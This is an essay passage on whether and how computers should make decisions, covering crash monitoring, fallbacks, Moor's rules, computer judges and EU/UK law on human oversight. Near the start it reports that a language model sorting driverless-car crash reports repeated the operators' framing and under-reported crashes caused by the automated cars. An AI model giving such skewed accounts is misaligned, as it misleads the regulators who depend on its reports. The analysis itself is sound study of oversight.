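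IIHS considers the American data on driverless cars too poor for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues read hundreds of crash reports by hand and write that this can't continue as the number of cars grows. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort the reports instead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way. The companies that operate the cars write these reports, and Jang concluded that the model had reproduced their framing. Jang used the recorded contact points for the main analysis of who hit whom. Regulators who want to automate monitoring would be wise to do the same rather than rely on an operator's own account of its crashes.

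The remaining safeguard is a safe fallback for cases the machine can't decide. In MASAI, the software failed to process 342 scans, and those women got the standard screening instead. By contrast, when information was missing, Robodebt used the person's average income and issued them a debt.

A fallback can be dangerous in an unexpected situation. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. According to a technical review that Cruise commissioned, the car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the software did not detect that she was under the car.

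Fallbacks also need people to carry them out. Sending 342 scans to radiologists was easy because those radiologists were already reading scans every day. If the AI had failed for everybody, they would have had to do about 79% more readings, 109,692 instead of 61,248. A hospital that had used the AI to employ fewer radiologists could not have done the extra readings, and women would have waited longer for their results.

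## Should people keep some decisions that computers would make better?

A hospital that screens for cancer with AI has a practical reason to keep its radiologists, because they can take over if the software fails. Even if the software never failed and read every scan better than the radiologists, the hospital could still ask whether a person ought to decide. That question is about authority rather than competence. In Moor's terms, a skilled computer has the ability to decide, but people have to grant it the power, and they may have reasons to refuse.

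### Three rules that Moor rejected

Moor considered three general rules for limiting what computers decide, and gave a counterexample to each.

One possible rule is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. A computer could competently decide which shoe someone puts on first, but that would pointlessly intrude on the person's life. But Moor thought that if a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives than people's did, there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if people wanted to make those decisions themselves.

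Whether people should keep a decision depends partly on who wants to make it. A surgeon who prefers to trust human judgment asks patients to bear the risk. A patient who turns down the best treatment bears most of the risk, and doctors usually respect that choice even when they think it is a mistake. The counterexample is much stronger against the surgeon than against the patient.

Another rule is that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Moor replied that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights, is so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept slightly worse decisions from a computer than to have people do it. This is easy to accept if the computer's mistakes only spoil goods, but harder if they injure customers, because the factory would then be protecting its workers by endangering other people.

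Moor thought the most reasonable rule was that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. He asked readers to imagine that computers drive much more safely than people, and that accidents soar whenever people override them. In that case, it would be better to make overriding impossible. Waymo's driverless cars now crash less often than human drivers do, but nobody has shown that accidents would soar if passengers could intervene. Even if passengers could not override the cars, a city could still take them off its roads, which is the kind of oversight that Kuflik thought people must keep.

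Moor concluded that people should judge each use of a computer by its consequences. Freedom, skill and control all matter, but none of them is always decisive.

### Can people keep the choice of values?

Moor made one exception. He thought computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or which take priority. His examples include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth.

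Moor's exception for basic goals follows from his view of evidence. A court can check a bail program's predictions against what defendants later did, because it already knows that it wants less crime and less needless jailing. If a computer decided that its own welfare mattered more than people's, people could not use its record to judge whether it was right, because they need basic goals to assess a record. Moor thought this limit would rule out very little, since people rarely change their basic goals.

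Johnson argues that the limit is impossible to keep, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined with computer decision making. An invented bail program shows how this can happen. The program estimates each defendant's chance of committing a crime if released, and the court jails everyone above some threshold. For defendants right at the threshold:

people jailed to prevent one crime = 1 ÷ threshold

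With a threshold of 20%, the court is willing to jail five people to prevent one crime, although four of them would have done nothing. With a threshold of 50%, it is willing to jail only two people to prevent one crime. Facts about the defendants can't settle which threshold is right, because the choice sets a priority between liberty and safety. Moor wanted people to decide such priorities.

If the engineers train the program to be right as often as possible, it will jail anyone whose risk is above 50%, because that person is more likely to offend than not. This treats one needless jailing as exactly as bad as one crime, and people at the court may never have discussed whether the two are equally bad.

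Moor could reply that the engineers, rather than the computer, chose this priority without noticing. That seems correct, but it means his limit protects people less than it appears to. The limit forbids a machine to choose values, but people can still build values into a machine by accident.

The limit is easiest to apply where people can see the value in question. A court can read a threshold, debate it and change it. It would have more trouble with a language model that reads parole files and ranks the prisoners, because nobody wrote down how much weight remorse should get compared with the seriousness of the crime. Testers could change one fact at a time in the files and see how the ranking changes, but they would learn only about the facts they thought to test.

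Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, makes a similar distinction, but between original and derivative decisions. A governing body that writes the rules of a sport makes original decisions, while a referee who applies them makes derivative ones. On this view, computers may make derivative decisions but should leave original ones to people. Alrawashdeh admits that the distinction is often blurred. In the bail program, for example, estimating a defendant's risk is derivative and setting the threshold is original, but the same few lines of code may do both.

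### Who answers for a computer's decision?

Alrawashdeh draws the line there because of responsibility. Suppose a young woman arrives at a hospital with chest pain. A nurse follows the hospital's guidelines, which treat young women as low-risk, and puts her near the back of the queue. She has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, since the nurse applied them correctly. The same would be true if a computer had applied them. But if a computer had also written the guidelines, there might be nobody to hold responsible.

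This depends on what responsibility is. Alrawashdeh follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who connected it with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. It makes sense to resent a person who punches you, but not a cat that bites you, because the cat doesn't understand moral reasons. Alrawashdeh thinks a computer could not fully understand them either unless it were conscious and could feel pain. Someone harmed by a computer's original decision could not confront the wrongdoer face to face about the harm.

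Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could ever be morally responsible for its decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett thought that a future machine might be a candidate for moral responsibility if, among other things, it could have beliefs about its own beliefs. John Snapper thought that computers could make deliberate choices but could not regret them, and so could not be morally responsible for them.

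People can hold someone to account without settling that dispute. Moor assumed that computers can cause harm but cannot answer for it legally or morally, and concluded that the people who use them must. For as long as a computer makes decisions, its users should be able to say how they know it is competent and why using it is better than using a person for the task.

Moor gave an example of how people use computers to avoid responsibility for their decisions. A company's spokesman announces that a computer has decided to lay off 20% of the staff. In fact, the managers chose the 20%, and the computer only worked out which employees had the least seniority. Blaming the computer hides the managers' choice of how many people to lay off, which was the decision that most needed defending.

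Even when people want to find out who is responsible, it can be difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several obstacles that Helen Nissenbaum identified. Many people build a large system, and the person who made a mistake is usually not the person who ran the program when it did harm. Programmers treat some faults as inevitable. Companies own and profit from their software but often refuse liability for it. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it might blame the software company, which might blame the bank for using the program on the wrong kind of loan.

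This is a reason to agree, before a computer starts work, who will answer for what it does, but it does not show that computers should not decide. Alrawashdeh accepts this solution and would let computers decide whenever their decisions trace back to a person who is willing to take responsibility for them.

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley argues that computers are already more accountable than people, because companies can monitor them closely and alter them in ways that nobody would accept for an employee. In Masley's parody, a company discovers that a few of its 20 million representatives give terrible advice, so it kills all 20 million and replaces them with better ones. Software companies do something like this whenever they replace a faulty model.

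The owner of a program can correct it, which is a real advantage, but a person it harmed may not be able to get an answer, or even find out what went wrong. Australia's government could have switched Robodebt off on any day, but it ran the scheme for four years.

### What refusing a computer can cost

People who keep a computer out of a decision are also responsible for the consequences. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, made this point against Weizenbaum, who was appalled when psychiatrists suggested using his chatbot for therapy. Most people could not afford a psychotherapist, so their choice was between a computer and no therapy. D'Amato thought that anyone who wanted to forbid the computer should first show that it did considerable harm.

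D'Amato also saw how such a program might do harm. Suppose a patient says he would feel better if he dropped botulism germs into a city's water supply. A program without the word "botulism" in its vocabulary might encourage him. Today's language models can explain what botulism is, but D'Amato worried more generally that no programmer could list every such danger in advance, which is the same as the neo-intuitionist objection.

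When a decision affects someone's liberty, refusing to use a better program can do serious harm. In the bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, following a program's ranking could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. If a court that jails 1,000 defendants a year could achieve the full reduction, leaving the decisions to its judges would mean jailing 419 people unnecessarily. The court would find it hard to justify this to them by saying it preferred to have a human decide. The simulation might overstate the benefit, but that is a reason to test the program in a trial, not to ignore it.

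A computer's ability to make a better decision matters less when the decision's value depends partly on who makes it. If a program could predict an election result perfectly, nobody would conclude that people no longer needed to vote. The difficult cases lie between bail and elections. Judging may be one of them, since a court's ruling has to be correct and also have authority over the people who lose.

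### Should computers be judges?

D'Amato imagined a computer that would decide points of law. Juries would still establish the facts, and a lawyer would type them in. The program would have learned from thousands of past cases, each with about fifty facts and a result, scored +1 if the plaintiff won and −1 if the defendant did. It would then find the past cases most like the new one and print a score. A score of 0.9 would mean that the law strongly favoured the plaintiff, and −0.1 that it slightly favoured the defendant.

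D'Amato suggested starting with procedural questions, such as which court should hear a case or which state's law applies. Disputes over these questions take a lot of time and money because the side with the weaker case nearly always gains from delay. He thought most people would rather have a cheap, prompt answer to such a question than a perfect one. He would not have started with criminal trials, because American juries can acquit a defendant even when the law says they should convict, and a computer that had to follow the law could not offer this protection.

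Close cases, with scores between −0.05 and 0.05, could go to a higher court, but a case that changes the law may not look close. In 1965 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin heard a claim about a car accident in Nebraska. Everyone involved, including the insurer, was based in Wisconsin. A long line of precedents required the court to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, under which the injured passenger would probably have recovered nothing. The court abandoned those precedents and applied Wisconsin law. A program trained on those precedents would have chosen Nebraska law with a high score, so no higher court would have reviewed the case.

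D'Amato discussed this case and proposed a second check. The program would compare its result with what judges had said about the state's public policy, and a court would make the final decision. However, judges often state a policy for the first time in the case that needs it. D'Amato accepted that his computer would freeze the law, but thought that legislatures could update it instead of judges. Legislatures would at least warn people in advance, whereas a judge who changes the law harms someone who relied on the old version.

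He was too optimistic about bias. He wrote that computers have no biases unless somebody programs them in, but his computer learns from the decisions of judges, who he thought were biased. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's work on bail later showed that leaving out the parties' race and wealth would not be enough to remove the bias.

Smith (1998), in *Machine Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, objected that D'Amato's question rests on two delusions. One, which Smith blamed on Descartes, is that intelligence can exist without a human body. The other is Leibniz's belief that people could settle their disputes by calculation if they expressed their thoughts in a precise enough language. To argue that intelligence needs a body, Smith cited patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had damage to the emotional parts of their brains. They could work out the best plan but not act on it. This is weak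 evidence against a computer judge, which would only need to work out the right ruling and print it. Smith also said that no computer could handle language as well as a two-year-old, which was fair in 1998 but is no longer true.

Van den Herik took up the question in his 1991 inaugural lecture at Leiden, in the Netherlands. According to Schmidt's *Ought Computers Adjudicate?* (2007), van den Herik predicted that computers would one day judge better than people, though perhaps not until 2984. He also expected that a computer that had given impeccable advice for three months would become the judge, whatever anyone thought about it. Schmidt doubted the second prediction, since computers play excellent chess but people have not handed their chess tournaments over to them.

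Schmidt then assumed that computers did judge consistently better than people, and looked for a reason why they still ought not to. He began with what makes any court legitimate:

legitimacy = value the court returns − value people put into it

People pay taxes to fund the court and give up some freedom by accepting its authority. In return they get security, even if they never bring a case. The result must not be negative for society as a whole, or for any one group among the court's managers, its staff and the public. An objection succeeds only if it shows that replacing the judges with computers would *necessarily* make one of these results negative.

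Schmidt tested four objections and found that none succeeded. Dutch law implies that judges must be human, but legislatures can change it. Computers have no morality of their own, but they can apply rules consistently, and he thought that a party who loses a case needs accurate reasons more than empathy. Nobody knows how to measure freedom and security on a single scale, but if computers already judge better than people, they must handle this somehow. Lastly, philosophers say that facts alone cannot prove what ought to happen. That would count against human judges too, and courts rarely try to prove their rulings in this sense.

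This test is hard to pass, because an objection has to show that the harm is unavoidable. The reply about freedom and security also depends entirely on the assumption that computers judge better. So Schmidt's argument shows that if everyone agreed that the computers were better, it would be hard to say why they should not judge, but it leaves open what "better" means for a judge.

Schmidt proposed that computers take over the predictable cases at once. The Netherlands had done something similar in the 1990s, when it moved minor traffic offences from judges to an automatic administrative process. Unexpected cases did not worry him much. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a person could steal electricity, although the criminal code covered only the theft of tangible objects. Schmidt thought that little would have been lost if the court had kept to its established policy, because parliament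 would then have had to change the law, which would have been more democratic.

He went further and suggested that a ruling in a predictable area is poor if it departs from the prediction. But one of his own examples shows that predictable rulings can be wrong. He writes that statistics showed American judges consistently discriminating against Black defendants in sentencing, and that the legislature restricted the judges' freedom for this reason.

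### What if nobody knows which decision is better?

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) focuses on what "better" means. The title refers to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary judge Hercules, who can always find the right answer. Many lawyers who favour machines say that people have a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Cox replies that judges often know all the facts and still don't know what they ought to do, which philosophers call normative uncertainty.

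The usual solution is to pick the most plausible theory of what a judge should do and build it into the machine. Cox thinks this is a mistake, partly because the favoured theory sometimes allows either ruling while another plausible theory allows only a ruling for the plaintiff. Both theories then allow a ruling for the plaintiff, but a machine that uses only the favoured one might rule for the defendant.

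Theories can also disagree about how much is at stake. Suppose a judge is 90% confident in a theory that favours the defendant but treats a ruling for the plaintiff as a minor mistake. The judge gives a 10% chance to another theory, on which a ruling for the defendant would be a terrible injustice. If the minor mistake counts as a harm of 1 and the injustice as a harm of 50, then:

expected harm of ruling for the plaintiff = 0.90 × 1 = 0.9

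expected harm of ruling for the defendant = 0.10 × 50 = 5

A judge who takes both theories seriously should rule for the plaintiff, but a machine with only the favoured theory built in would rule for the defendant in every such case.

This is harder than the numbers make it look. Cox points out that rival theories may not measure harm on the same scale, and that no one has solved this problem, so human judges have no reliable method either. A machine could in principle consider several theories at once, and Cox notes that engineers are working on systems that are uncertain about their own goals. The argument counts against machines committed to a single theory, but it does not show that people are better at judging.

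Cox also rejects a popular argument for human judges, that only they can tell the losing side the real reasons for a decision. Suppose a runaway driverless car is heading for a group of students. A bystander hacks into it and makes it swerve, which saves the students but injures a cyclist, who sues. The judge is torn equally between a theory on which the emergency excuses the bystander and one on which it does not. Under both theories, the wrong answer is a serious injustice. The judge may reasonably toss a coin, but can't say so in the written opinion, because a coin toss is no basis for deciding the case under either theory. The judge instead writes that the emergency was a complete defence, and the cyclist never learns that a coin toss decided the case.

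This example is extreme, but it does not depend on the judge being lazy or prejudiced. The judge also knows the real reason, unlike the shoppers who chose stockings.

Cox would ask how much to decide at once, rather than who decides better. Using a machine usually means deciding thousands of cases in advance. This suits driving, where there is no time to think and even people rely on rules such as not swerving for squirrels. That rule works badly for kangaroos, which are dangerous to hit. But if kangaroos are rare enough, a self-driving car that handles them badly may still be safer overall than a human driver. Courts have more time, and part of their job is to decide hard cases that nobody has settled. Cox therefore sees more reason not to decide those cases in advance, but admits having no general answer.

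### Where the law draws the line

European Union law restricts some automated decisions even when a computer would make them more accurately than a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court extended the rule to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily.

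The article has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The EU's AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, lending and courts as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this requirement was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses.

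Article 14 is close to the rule about overriding that Moor rejected. It hardly applies to his example of the cars, because the Act leaves road vehicles mostly to separate safety laws. But a similar problem arose with the bail judges, who made results worse by overriding an algorithm. The article only requires that people be able to reverse a decision, so a court could comply with it and still discourage its judges from overriding.

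The United Kingdom used to have the same rule as Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed it. Organisations may now let a computer make most significant decisions alone, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A lender in the EU still needs an exception to the general prohibition before it can let a computer make such a decision alone.

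How competent computers are does not explain these rules well. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but it also requires human oversight however accurate they are.

One argument for keeping some of these decisions with people is based on dignity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that a computer should not judge people unless it can recognise that it shares in their humanity, because otherwise it would lack compassion. The preamble to the AI Act seems closest to this idea when it says that the final decision in court must remain "a human-driven activity", with no exception for a machine that judges better. However, Cox reports the reply that an official can treat a person as a number just as easily as a machine can. And if Article 22 of the GDPR existed only to protect dignity, it would be odd for its prohibition to exempt a lender when a contract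 made automation necessary.

Accountability best fits EU and UK law, which lets people contest a decision and bring it before someone with the power to change it. But the law does not guarantee that the second decision will be more accurate. A baker who contests an automatic loan refusal can get a loan officer to review the application, but neither the EU nor the UK requires the officer to judge loans better than the program does.
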